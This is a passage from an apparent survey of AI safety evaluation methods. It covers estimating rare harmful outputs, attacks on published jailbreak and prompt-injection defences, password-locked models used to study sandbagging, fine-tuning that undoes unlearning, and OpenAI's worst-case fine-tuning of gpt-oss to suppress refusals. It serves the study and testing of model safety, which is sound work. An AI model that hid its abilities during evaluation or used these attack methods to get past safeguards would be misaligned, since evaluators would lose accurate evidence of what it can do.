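The difficulty is choosing q. Wu and Hilton's gradient method measures how much each possible token at each position raises the target's logit, makes the helpful tokens more common, and repeats. It treats positions separately, so it misses tokens that matter only in combination. Their random-walk method changes one token of an input at a time and spends most of its time on inputs where the target's logit is high, so it can find these combinations.

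Both methods have to find inputs that produce the output. If they find none, the estimate is zero, and a tester cannot tell whether the output is impossible or the search was poor. Activation extrapolation tries to avoid this by working with the model's last internal activations, the vector of numbers from which it computes its logits. Wu and Hilton's main version works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activation vectors.
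2. Choose a direction in which a small change would make the target token win.
3. Split each vector into its part along that direction and the remainder.
4. Combine every part with every remainder, which turns n real vectors into n² synthetic ones.
5. Report the share of synthetic vectors for which the target token wins.

Splitting 65,000 real vectors into two parts each and recombining the parts in every possible pairing gives about 4.3 billion synthetic vectors, enough to detect an event with a probability of 10^-9 that never occurred in the sample. The method assumes that the two parts are statistically independent, and it gains nothing if one part alone determines the outcome. A simpler version fits a normal distribution to the difference between the target's logit and the highest logit, then estimates the probability from the tail.

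Wu and Hilton report mean squared errors on a logarithmic scale. The table converts them into factors, so 5 means the estimate was typically five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Bell curve fitted to the logit gap | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, gradient | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
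| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did better on all three models, and the random walk lost the least accuracy as the models grew. The recombination method remained less accurate even with many more samples, so its main error comes from assuming independence. The reported results overstate the accuracy of every method, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester would not have in practice.

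Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation worth pursuing, and use a hash function to illustrate why. SHA-256 is a standard program that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. Treating the output as random gives an estimate of 2^-256. Similarly, an estimate based on how a model works could in principle succeed even when no search can find an input that produces the output, but so far the methods for doing this have been less accurate than importance sampling.

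### Reaching a rare event in stages

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and targets but replaced the recombination step. Its method starts with 2,000 activation vectors and measures how far the target's logit falls short of the highest rival logit for each one. It keeps the 40% with the smallest shortfall, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy at random without letting its shortfall exceed the cutoff for that 40%. It repeats this until the target token has the highest logit. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that survived each round, so the method can estimate a probability of 10^-9 in about 23 rounds, each with a 40% survival rate.

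Parulekar and Liu also changed how estimates are scored. Wu and Hilton's main error measure is undefined when an estimate is exactly zero, so they needed the fitted curve. Parulekar and Liu's rule gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty, and has a setting that controls how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. The rule is proper, meaning that an estimator gets the best score by reporting the true probability.

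The ranking depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. When overestimates and underestimates carried about the same penalty, staged resampling outperformed the older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, recombination performed best because it tends to overestimate. Underestimates are the dangerous error in a claim that a model cannot do something, so recombination may be the better choice for a safety case even though it is less accurate.

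The errors of staged resampling also varied widely. Their standard deviation across targets ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude (a factor of 5 to more than 1,000), depending on the model and inputs. Much of this variation seems to come from the distribution that the method assumes for the activations. Parulekar and Liu tried several distributions on 12 targets with the hardest inputs, random hexadecimal characters. Estimates were at least a thousand times too low for 11 targets with a bell curve, for one with the heavier-tailed curve they normally use, and for none with a still heavier tail. A tester who did not know the true probabilities would have no direct way to tell which tail was right. Some of the vectors that the method visits may also not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu therefore call the results diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

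### Whole answers from larger models

Because a dangerous answer is more than a single rare token, several groups have fixed the prompt and estimated how often random sampling produces a complete answer of a given kind. Angell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by steering its internal activations, sample answers from that version, and reweight them to match their probabilities under the original model. With 500 samples, they estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, where the same number of plain samples would include no such answer 95% of the time.

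Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They generate many weighted answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy those that seem likely to lead to the event and drop some of the others. The copies split the original answer's weight equally. Suppose there are 1,000 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.001. If the program makes 100 copies of one, each copy has a weight of 0.00001, and two copies that end in the event add 0.00002 to the estimated probability. The estimate is correct on average however the program decides which answers to copy, but a poor method makes it vary widely between runs.

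They tested this on TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, and estimated how often it turned one opening into a toxic story. Plain sampling of about a million stories put the rate at 1.24 × 10^-5. With 14,336 samples per run, the average of 40 runs differed from that rate by 1% to 4% for the best settings, and by 10% and 35% for two rival methods, one of them Angell and colleagues'.

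These percentages overstate the precision. The reference rate rests on about 13 toxic stories, so its standard error is nearly 30%. The estimates from single runs had a standard deviation about one and a half times the estimate, and the best setting was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Ranking partial stories by a toxicity classifier alone was less efficient than plain sampling, because the opening words of a story that later turns toxic usually look harmless. The better settings first grouped stories by the model's internal activations and switched to the classifier later. When the program grouped stories at random, 91% of runs returned zero.

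Liu, Didier and colleagues estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B, a model of a size people use in practice, gives harmful answers to prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark. With 1,024 samples per run, their method had errors of 14% to 26% in three categories, compared with 31% to 129% for competing methods. But the true rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough for 1,024 plain samples to produce a few harmful answers. The evidence from larger models does not yet cover rates that plain sampling would miss.

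The method also helps with negative claims because its samples can be reused when people revise what counts as harmful, as they often do. Liu, Didier and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story after the run and reused the same samples, with errors of 1% to 14%. Estimates from the competing methods, whose samples targeted the old definition, were about 60% too low.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a method from statistical physics to estimate how often an 8-million-parameter TinyStories model writes text that a standard readability formula scores as very hard to read. Their program cuts a story at a random point, rewrites the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version, favouring harder text. They repeated this with increasingly strong preferences for harder text, then mathematically removed the effect of those preferences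 from the estimates. With about 400 million generated tokens, the same number as in 4.2 million ordinary samples, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could. In the far tail, doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates by nearly their own size, so those are probably right only to an order of magnitude.

Many of the most extreme rare texts repeated a syllable dozens of times, and the model gave the repetition a high probability of continuing once it had begun. Nothing in the ordinary stories would have led a tester to expect this, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting rare outputs from typical ones.

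### Forecasting from the largest values in a small sample

All these methods use a lot of computation on one prompt or one artificial distribution. A developer more often has a few hundred realistic prompts, none of which produced the output, and wants to know what will happen with a hundred thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that these prompts differ in how likely they are to produce the output. One may have a probability of 10^-12 and another 10^-4. How fast the highest probabilities rise as the sample grows gives information about larger samples.

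Jones and colleagues compute the probability p that each prompt elicits the output, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). According to extreme-value theory, the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. They assume one of these, the Gumbel, for which the highest score increases linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

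Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies log p by the same factor, where p is the best prompt's probability of producing the output. Suppose p is typically 10^-6 for the best of 100 prompts and 10^-4 for the best of 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, so the forecast is 10^-2.7, or about 1 in 460, for 10,000 prompts and 10^-1.8, or 1 in 60, for 100,000. Even if every prompt in the test failed, the forecast would be that the best of 100,000 prompts works after a few dozen tries.

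The researchers tested the forecasts on four models from Anthropic, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using machine-written requests for dangerous information. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting for 90,000 requests from 900. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some errors must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

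Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific string, because a single run of the model gives that probability. To estimate the probability of any useful answer, the researchers had to sample each request at least 100 times, and they did so only for a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. For that model, they correctly predicted three times out of four whether the best request would work more than half the time. The sampling method also needs about ten prompts that have already worked at least once in repeated sampling, since a measured probability of zero has no usable score. It therefore can't produce an estimate if the model never produces the output during sampling.

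The forecasts depend heavily on the assumed tail. Jones and colleagues also fitted a log-normal curve to all the scores. Its forecasts of how often a prompt would exceed a set probability were off by three to four orders of magnitude on average, compared with about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the Gumbel forecasts, which supports using the Gumbel for these data. A developer can make a similar check by fitting the line to 100 prompts and comparing it with the next 900. However, in the tests with repeated sampling, many of the highest values followed the line but some did not.

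No such check can detect a separate, rarer kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses an unusual approach that works half the time. A sample of 1,000 will contain no such prompt 98% of the time, and the fitted line will be the same as if none existed. A sample of 100,000 has an 86% chance of containing at least one. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a small sample may miss the extreme tail. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but they did not have the computing power to test this.

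### A slope to climb and a distribution to draw from

Except for the formula for exact strings, these methods all need a quantity that rises before the event occurs, such as a logit, a toxicity score or the probability that a failed prompt would have worked. Dorman and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem for properties that are zero almost everywhere, and suggest having experts or reward models supply a smoother substitute. A model that answers only after an exact password may provide no such quantity. If partly correct passwords score no higher than random ones, the estimate can be zero even though the model answers whenever it receives the password.

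These estimates also need a specified distribution of inputs, or a fixed prompt. Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as test prompts, and say they did not study adversaries who adapt. Someone who finds the one prompt in a billion that produces the output can send it every time, so a probability of 10^-9 over ordinary prompts does not limit what that person can get.

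Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution that gives every possible input some probability, so that a low enough estimate would also cover any input an adversary chose. But to rule out every input, the estimate has to be reliable below the probability of the least likely one. If the inputs are the 10^94 strings of 20 tokens from the first section, all equally likely, that probability is about 10^-94. Wu and Hilton tested probabilities only down to 10^-9, on models with at most four layers, and the best method in those tests was typically off by a factor of about five.

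## What a failed search for an eliciting input shows

People who want a particular output from a model try a prompt, read the reply and adjust the next prompt, rather than choosing prompts at random. An evaluator can search the same way. A failed search is evidence against the model's ability to produce that output only to the extent that the same search would have succeeded on a model with that ability.

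### Searching over inputs

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) treats this kind of search as an optimisation problem. The evaluator defines a score for pairs of a prompt and an output, for example one that is high when the prompt is French and the output is English. The evaluator then looks for a high-scoring pair in which the model, decoding greedily, gives exactly that output for that prompt. The search is hard because very few prompts meet this condition, and because prompts consist of separate tokens, so the evaluator can't improve the score by changing a prompt in small, continuous steps.

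"Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization" drops the strict condition that a prompt produce the target output and instead adds the logarithm of that output's probability to the score, so prompts score higher as they get closer. Its search changed one token at a time and found French prompts that GPT-2 continued in English, and hundreds of prompts that led GPT-2 to insult celebrities. Like the rare-event methods, the search needs near misses to score higher than complete misses.

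Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most attacks on language models as a single loop. The attacker proposes some prompts, scores the results, keeps the best and uses them to make new proposals. The kinds of search differ mainly in who or what makes the proposals:

- *Gradient-guided search* calculates from the weights which token changes would raise the score, so it needs full access to the model. It can reach strings that no person would write, but it is slow and unreliable. One well-known version takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, about 256,000 in all, to find a string of 20 tokens.
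- *Automated rewriting* uses a second language model to propose new wordings. It needs only the target's replies and a way to score them, and it can produce fluent prompts in large numbers.
- *Human experts* need no more than a chat window, and they bring ideas that programs miss. They are expensive, and their skill varies a great deal.

Simple programs were far better than people at finding adversarial inputs for image classifiers, but Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that skilled people still routinely did better than programs against language models.

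A large number of automated attempts may also cover less of the input space than it seems to. Some systems train the attacking model during the search, rewarding it for prompts that worked. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) examines how such attackers narrow towards prompts like those that succeeded earlier, which leaves more of the space untested.

Whether a search finds an eliciting input can depend on the search method. Nasr and colleagues adapted existing kinds of attack to each of 12 published defences. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences were meant to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in the material it reads. A fixed list of known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while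 automated rewriting succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a contest with over 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed list succeeded in none. The defended models could produce the outputs even when the fixed list failed to elicit them, so its failures were no evidence of inability.

### How much a failed search is worth

Kaur gives a formula for the weight of a failed search. Let q1 be the probability that the search succeeds on a model that has the ability, and q0 the probability that it succeeds on a model that does not. After n independent searches, all of them failures,

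Likelihood ratio = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

Suppose a search has a 10% chance of failing if the model has the ability and a 90% chance if it doesn't. One failure then has a likelihood ratio of one ninth, so someone who began at even odds would lower the probability of the ability to 10%. A fixed benchmark comparing an output rate of 1 in 1,000 with half that rate would need about 4,400 prompts, none of them producing the output, to shift the odds as far.

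If q1 stays at 0.9 but q0 rises to 0.85, one failure has a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, and lowers the probability only to 40%. Five failures in a row bring the ratio to 0.13, which is still weaker evidence than a single failure of the first search. Both searches succeed on 90% of the models that have the ability, so a reader cannot tell from a published attack success rate how strongly a failure counts as evidence against the ability.

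Kaur was comparing a risky model with an acceptable one, either of which might sometimes produce the output. For a claim that a model cannot produce it, q0 covers only false successes. The scorer might accept a wrong answer, the prompt might supply the answer, or the procedure might teach it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), for example, training on the test task sometimes raised the scores of models that had been hiding nothing. A search that only changes the prompt, with careful scoring, should have a q0 near zero. The ratio is then about 1 − q1, so it depends almost entirely on how often the search succeeds on a model with the ability.

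As the first section noted, the exponent n counts whole campaigns, not the prompts within them. An expert who starts with a wrong idea of what might work may carry it into every prompt, so the last failure adds very little to the ones before. The 90% is also a rate per campaign, so it already includes everything the expert learns along the way. Treating a hundred such prompts as a hundred trials would mean raising one ninth to the hundredth power, giving odds of about 1 in 10^95 after a single afternoon's work. Kaur requires a second trial to use a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

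Separate campaigns, like repeated samples, can all miss an ability for the same reason. If every campaign succeeds on the same nine of ten capable models and none succeeds on the tenth, q1 is still 0.9, but five failed campaigns are no stronger evidence of inability than one. To check for this, an evaluator has to run several campaigns on each of several models known to have the ability.

### Password-locked models

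A model that shows its ability openly is a poor positive control, because any search would find the ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made controls with hidden abilities. They fine-tuned a model so that it answers well when the prompt contains a password and imitates a much weaker model when it does not. An evaluator who does not know the password then tries to elicit the strong performance, and the researchers can measure how much of it the evaluator recovers.

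Under one definition, a model has an ability if some prompt brings it out without supplying the ability itself. A prompt containing a French–English dictionary, for example, would supply the ability to translate single words.

Greenblatt and colleagues mostly tested fine-tuning. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could grade the model's answers, they used reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a reward more likely. This often worked, but it did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward.

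*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared more methods on locked models. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities in that study, but steering the model's internal activations could not, and only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

In August 2026, Le and colleagues tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores, while adding random noise to the weights recovered at most 3%. They also tested a more precise form of steering, which sets part of the model's activations to the values they have when the model answers properly. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap when those values came from runs with the password, but only about 28% on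 a test of hazardous knowledge when the password wasn't used at all.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) complicates the case for fine-tuning. The study compared several methods on three kinds of control built from Mistral models. The first kind has an ordinary password lock. The second has a hardened lock, made by further training that changes both the model's internal activations and its answers when the password is missing. The third is a larger model instructed to answer wrongly. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly.

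| Method | Locked, base model | Locked, chat model | Hardened lock, base model | Told to answer wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 15.6 |
| First words of the reply supplied | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 30.8 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 33.0 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 64.9 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 68.1 |

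On both ordinary locks, five worked examples recovered about 30 points more than full fine-tuning. On the model told to answer wrongly, fine-tuning scored more than 50 points higher than the worked examples, which lowered the score from 24% to 16%.

The number of demonstrations may explain part of the difference from the August results. In their main experiments, Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on four demonstrations, far fewer than Greenblatt and colleagues needed for multiple-choice questions. Using few demonstrations also makes results vary more between fine-tuning runs. On Qwen3-32B, another model told to answer wrongly, the standard deviation between runs was 19 points with four demonstrations and 2 points with sixteen.

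An evaluator who had tried only full fine-tuning on the locked chat model would have recorded 17.8%, less than the 25% expected from guessing, and could easily have concluded that the model could not answer the questions. A value of q1 therefore applies only to one procedure, with its settings, on one kind of control. Trying several methods and taking the best score is safer, but nearly every method fails on some locks. Le and colleagues built a hardened lock on which even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap, although the same model still scored within four points of the original when given the password.

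### Planted locks and natural gaps

Evaluators care about abilities that nobody hid on purpose but that a model doesn't show because no one has prompted it in the right way. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why a model deliberately locked with a password may represent these cases poorly. A locked model can follow a simple rule about the password, while an unintended failure to show an ability may depend on the context in more complicated ways. The researchers had also just trained the model to do the task well when given the password, so good answers were probably easier to elicit than they would be in an ordinary model. They conclude that their results are less informative about accidental failures of elicitation than about deliberate hiding.

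Their locks are also a weak test of searches over prompts, because the researchers did not try to make them resist clever prompting. This may explain the high scores for worked examples in the table. A prompt search that succeeds on 90% of such controls could succeed on a far smaller share of natural cases.

Some evidence suggests that the results do not depend on how the lock was added. In a toy task with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues compared models locked by fine-tuning with models that had learned the lock from the start of training. Those that had learned it from the start could also be unlocked, but needed two to four times as much data. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to produce models that answered wrongly whenever the prompt suggested a test, with no password involved. Their steering method recovered 95% to 101% of the gap when the answer was a single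 letter. When the models wrote out full answers, the method failed to restore fluent, correct answers in three of four runs. Le and colleagues leave open whether naturally occurring cases behave like either kind.

Most of these differences make planted abilities easier to find than natural ones, so a q1 measured on locked models is more likely to be too high than too low. A model that deliberately underperformed during an evaluation would weaken the inference further, as Kaur notes, because the rate measured on the control would no longer apply to that model.

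The 12 defended models are a more natural control, since nobody planted their weaknesses. The fixed list of attacks had an observed q1 of zero on the contest scenarios.

### Tests that weaken as models improve

Controls also go out of date. A search that reliably finds what last year's models could do may miss harder abilities in this year's. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. It places dangerous abilities on a single scale and takes as its estimate the highest level that any test has demonstrated. If a model's true level is y and r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u, then

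P(estimate ≤ z) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from z to y

This is the probability that every test between z and y missed. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate soon settles at an average of 1/k below the true level. The lag never disappears, because each advance adds a new stretch of the scale that the tests may miss.

Their main example has a scale from 0 to 10 and a danger threshold at 5. In the weaker of two scenarios, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 0.5, a model that rises to 10 has an 8% chance of never being caught above the threshold. If the sensitivity falls to 0.1 beyond level 6, that chance rises to 41%. By the same formula, this drop in sensitivity increases the average lag at level 10 from 2.0 to 4.6 units. Making the tests below level 6 four times as sensitive reduces the lag only to 3.6, since better tests of easy abilities reveal little about hard ones.

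Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and they say that real sensitivities are hard to infer from published evaluations. Their model also assumes that tests never report an ability that is absent. They expect sensitivity to fall because tests measure only stand-ins for the abilities of interest, because training a model out of visibly dangerous behaviour may leave less visible forms of it, and because competition between developers leaves little time to build new tests. Sensitivity could also rise for a while, since a skill that a model shows only in favourable settings becomes easier to detect once the model uses it everywhere.

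When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model that is often wrong, the locked models scored higher than Llama-7B but often well below their hidden level. Evaluators will be in a similar position when a model can do things they cannot demonstrate themselves.

### Evaluators against the public

However long an evaluator searches before release, the public may search for longer afterwards. If searching succeeds at a steady rate, then by the rule of three, an evaluator's 1,000 hours without success are compatible with as many as 3,000 successes in a million hours of public searching. On this view, a failed search provides almost no evidence about what will happen after release.

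One reply is that evaluators can extrapolate from search effort by running the search on positive controls and recording how long each one takes. If the search elicits 95% of the controls in the first 50 hours and almost none after that, the assumption of a steady rate of discovery is too pessimistic. Searching longer by the same methods would uncover few further abilities of the kind the controls represent.

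It is unclear how far such a curve can be extended. Jones, Tong and colleagues assumed a fixed distribution of prompts in their forecasts, and nobody has a comparable law for people who learn from each attempt. Kaur says the most important open question about the limits on what benchmarks can show is how adaptive search for rare outputs scales.

The public can also change methods. A curve fitted to the results of the contest's fixed list of attacks would have been flat at zero, and extrapolating it would not have predicted that people would succeed in every scenario. However, Nasr and colleagues did not need a new kind of attack to get their results. An evaluator who adapted the known kinds to each defence could have found the same weaknesses before release. The reply is therefore reasonable for known methods used with skill, but it does not cover methods not yet invented.

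Hours are also an imperfect measure of effort. An evaluator working with a developer may have the weights and token probabilities and be able to switch off filters, while outsiders see only the finished replies. Wider testing doesn't always produce better evidence either. Bova and colleagues point out that developers may prefer tests that make a released model look safe, and that specialist evaluators soon have to prepare for the next model. They doubt that testing after release quickly changes estimates of danger. But their argument concerns tests that people run to learn about a model, and someone who wants a dangerous output for private use has no reason to publish a success.

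The objection is strongest for models with published weights. Outsiders have the same access as the evaluator and no deadline, and the developer cannot withdraw the model if someone finds a prompt that works. Outsiders can also fine-tune the model, which a search over prompts does not test.

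## Altering the model to estimate the most it could do

A search over prompts gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Che and colleagues propose tampering tests, in which an evaluator also changes the model's weights or internal activations, which most users cannot do. This adds a safety margin, much as engineers design a building to carry several times its expected load in case their estimate is wrong. If the output still does not appear, a better prompt is less likely to produce it.

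Altering the model is a realistic test if its weights are published or might be stolen, or if customers can fine-tune it on the developer's servers. If people can reach the model only through a chat window, altering it is a substitute for trying the prompts nobody has tried yet. Experiments are needed to determine whether it is a good substitute.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

In the study described in the first section, Che and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of the eight unlearning methods, saving eight versions at even intervals each time. They also included one model published by another group, for a total of 65 models with the targeted biology knowledge suppressed to different degrees.

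They then ran eleven attacks. Five changed the input: two used searches guided by gradients, one used a search guided by the probability the model assigned to the text, one used wording proposed by a second language model, and one used a handwritten prefix. The other six tampered with the model itself: two disturbed its activations, one deleted 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. Of those three, one used unrelated encyclopaedia text and two used biology papers (one changing all the weights, the other only a small added set). Each attack applied the same change to every question, so none could work by giving away the answer to a particular question.

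A model that has forgotten how to write will fail any test of dangerous knowledge, so the researchers scored each unlearning method on what it spared as well as what it removed:

Unlearning score = (drop on WMDP-Bio − drop in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio score − score from guessing)

General ability is a weighted average of three tests, with half the weight on one that grades written answers. The score is 0 for the original model and 1 for a model reduced to guessing on WMDP-Bio with no loss elsewhere. The table shows three of the eight methods. Representation rerouting is the method from the first section.

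| Model | WMDP-Bio, no attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Written answers (out of 1) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 | 0 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The last method was designed to resist fine-tuning, and it was the only one that did so well. But it left the model barely able to write fluently, so this resistance has little value.

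Fine-tuning undid the other methods within 16 steps, according to Che and colleagues, although their list of settings also includes runs of 25 and 50 steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. A single step on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the weights (the next section covers how to check this). Fine-tuning took a few dozen passes through the model at most, compared with between 2,560 and 25,600 for the gradient-guided prompt searches.

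### What one attack reveals about another

Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to check whether the eleven attacks worked for related reasons. This method looks for a few combinations of measurements that account for most of the differences between cases. Three combinations accounted for 89% of the variation in how much the attacks raised the scores. A model that was vulnerable to one attack therefore tended to be vulnerable to similar ones, so an evaluator can learn something about untried attacks from the ones already tried. The results of the two attacks that fine-tuned models on biology papers differed somewhat from the rest.

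Some of this pattern may come from the choice of models. All 65 derive from the same original model, and most are neighbouring snapshots of the same few training runs, so they are far from 65 independent cases.

The more important result for claims about closed models is that the better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. In a harder test, co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute supplied an input attack that they kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. Some of the tampering results also helped predict how well the best input attack would do, but only modestly. Adding them to a prediction based on other input attacks raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

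### Why this is not a bound

The table's first row is an exception. On the original model, which is not one of the 65, the best input attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack reached 71%. Nobody had suppressed anything in that model, so fine-tuning had little to restore, and a well-chosen prompt helped more.

A bridge that holds twenty tonnes will hold ten, because both loads push in the same way and one is larger. Prompting and fine-tuning aren't larger and smaller amounts of the same thing. Write S(w, x) for the model's score with weights w and prompt x, and w₀ for the original weights. If an evaluator could search every permitted setting of the weights, including w₀ itself, together with every prompt, then

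max S(w, x) over all w and x ≥ max S(w₀, x) over all x

This is a theorem, but no one can carry out the search on the left. A real tampering test tries a few altered settings w′ with an ordinary prompt x′, so S(w′, x′) could be lower than the score that the best possible prompt would get from the original weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that tampering gives "tighter upper bounds", but "estimates" would be more accurate. The result is a lower bound even on what tampering can do, since a better training run might have brought out more.

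Several things could make the estimate too low. The fine-tuning may go badly, as it did on the locked models in the last section, where a few worked examples in the prompt did better. The evaluator may have no good demonstrations of the ability and no way to grade attempts at it. The developer may also have hardened the model against the kind of tampering used in the test. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that designers of tamper-resistant training often claim resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, but that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps when other groups attack them. Researchers have mostly tested fine-tuning, though compressing a model's weights or merging it with another model can also weaken its safeguards.

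The estimate also does not carry over well from one test to another. When Che and colleagues tried to use tampering results on WMDP-Bio to predict performance on another biology evaluation, by the UK institute, most correlations were weak.

An evaluator can reduce some of these risks by running the prompt search on both the original and altered models and reporting the highest score from any combination of prompt and model. Even so, such estimates have usually but not always been high enough, and that evidence comes from small models made from one original.

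### OpenAI's attempt on its own model

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as capable as they could in two dangerous domains, biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the attempt in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker who had skilled staff, expert data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not afford to train such a model from scratch.

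The researchers used reinforcement learning throughout. In one stage, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. For biology, they also trained it on biology questions and gave it practice using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which require finding a hidden string by breaking into a practice system or program.

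The researchers compared the model mainly with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below "High", its level for capabilities that significantly raise the risk of severe harm. They also compared it with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and, in biology, with human experts.

On one set of long biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3.

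In cybersecurity the training made hardly any difference. The score on professional-level challenges changed by less than the margin of error, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues have some evidence that the model lacked the ability and that poor training was not to blame. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove, and most of its failures were general, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach. But they also list reasons their attempt may have fallen short, including a small training set and simple supporting software. A positive control would have helped, but OpenAI had judged even the most capable released models to be well below High in cybersecurity, so it had none to use.

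According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either domain, even after this training. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations that outside reviewers had made about the method.

The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because an existing open model already scored about as well on most tests. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models. This made gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was, so the uneven comparison does not undermine the conclusion.

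### Open-weight releases in 2026

Few developers have followed this example. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models describe no tampering tests, and the only exception they knew of was gpt-oss. Another exception is Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, work by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst the model could do. NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, lists tests on versions with refusals suppressed.

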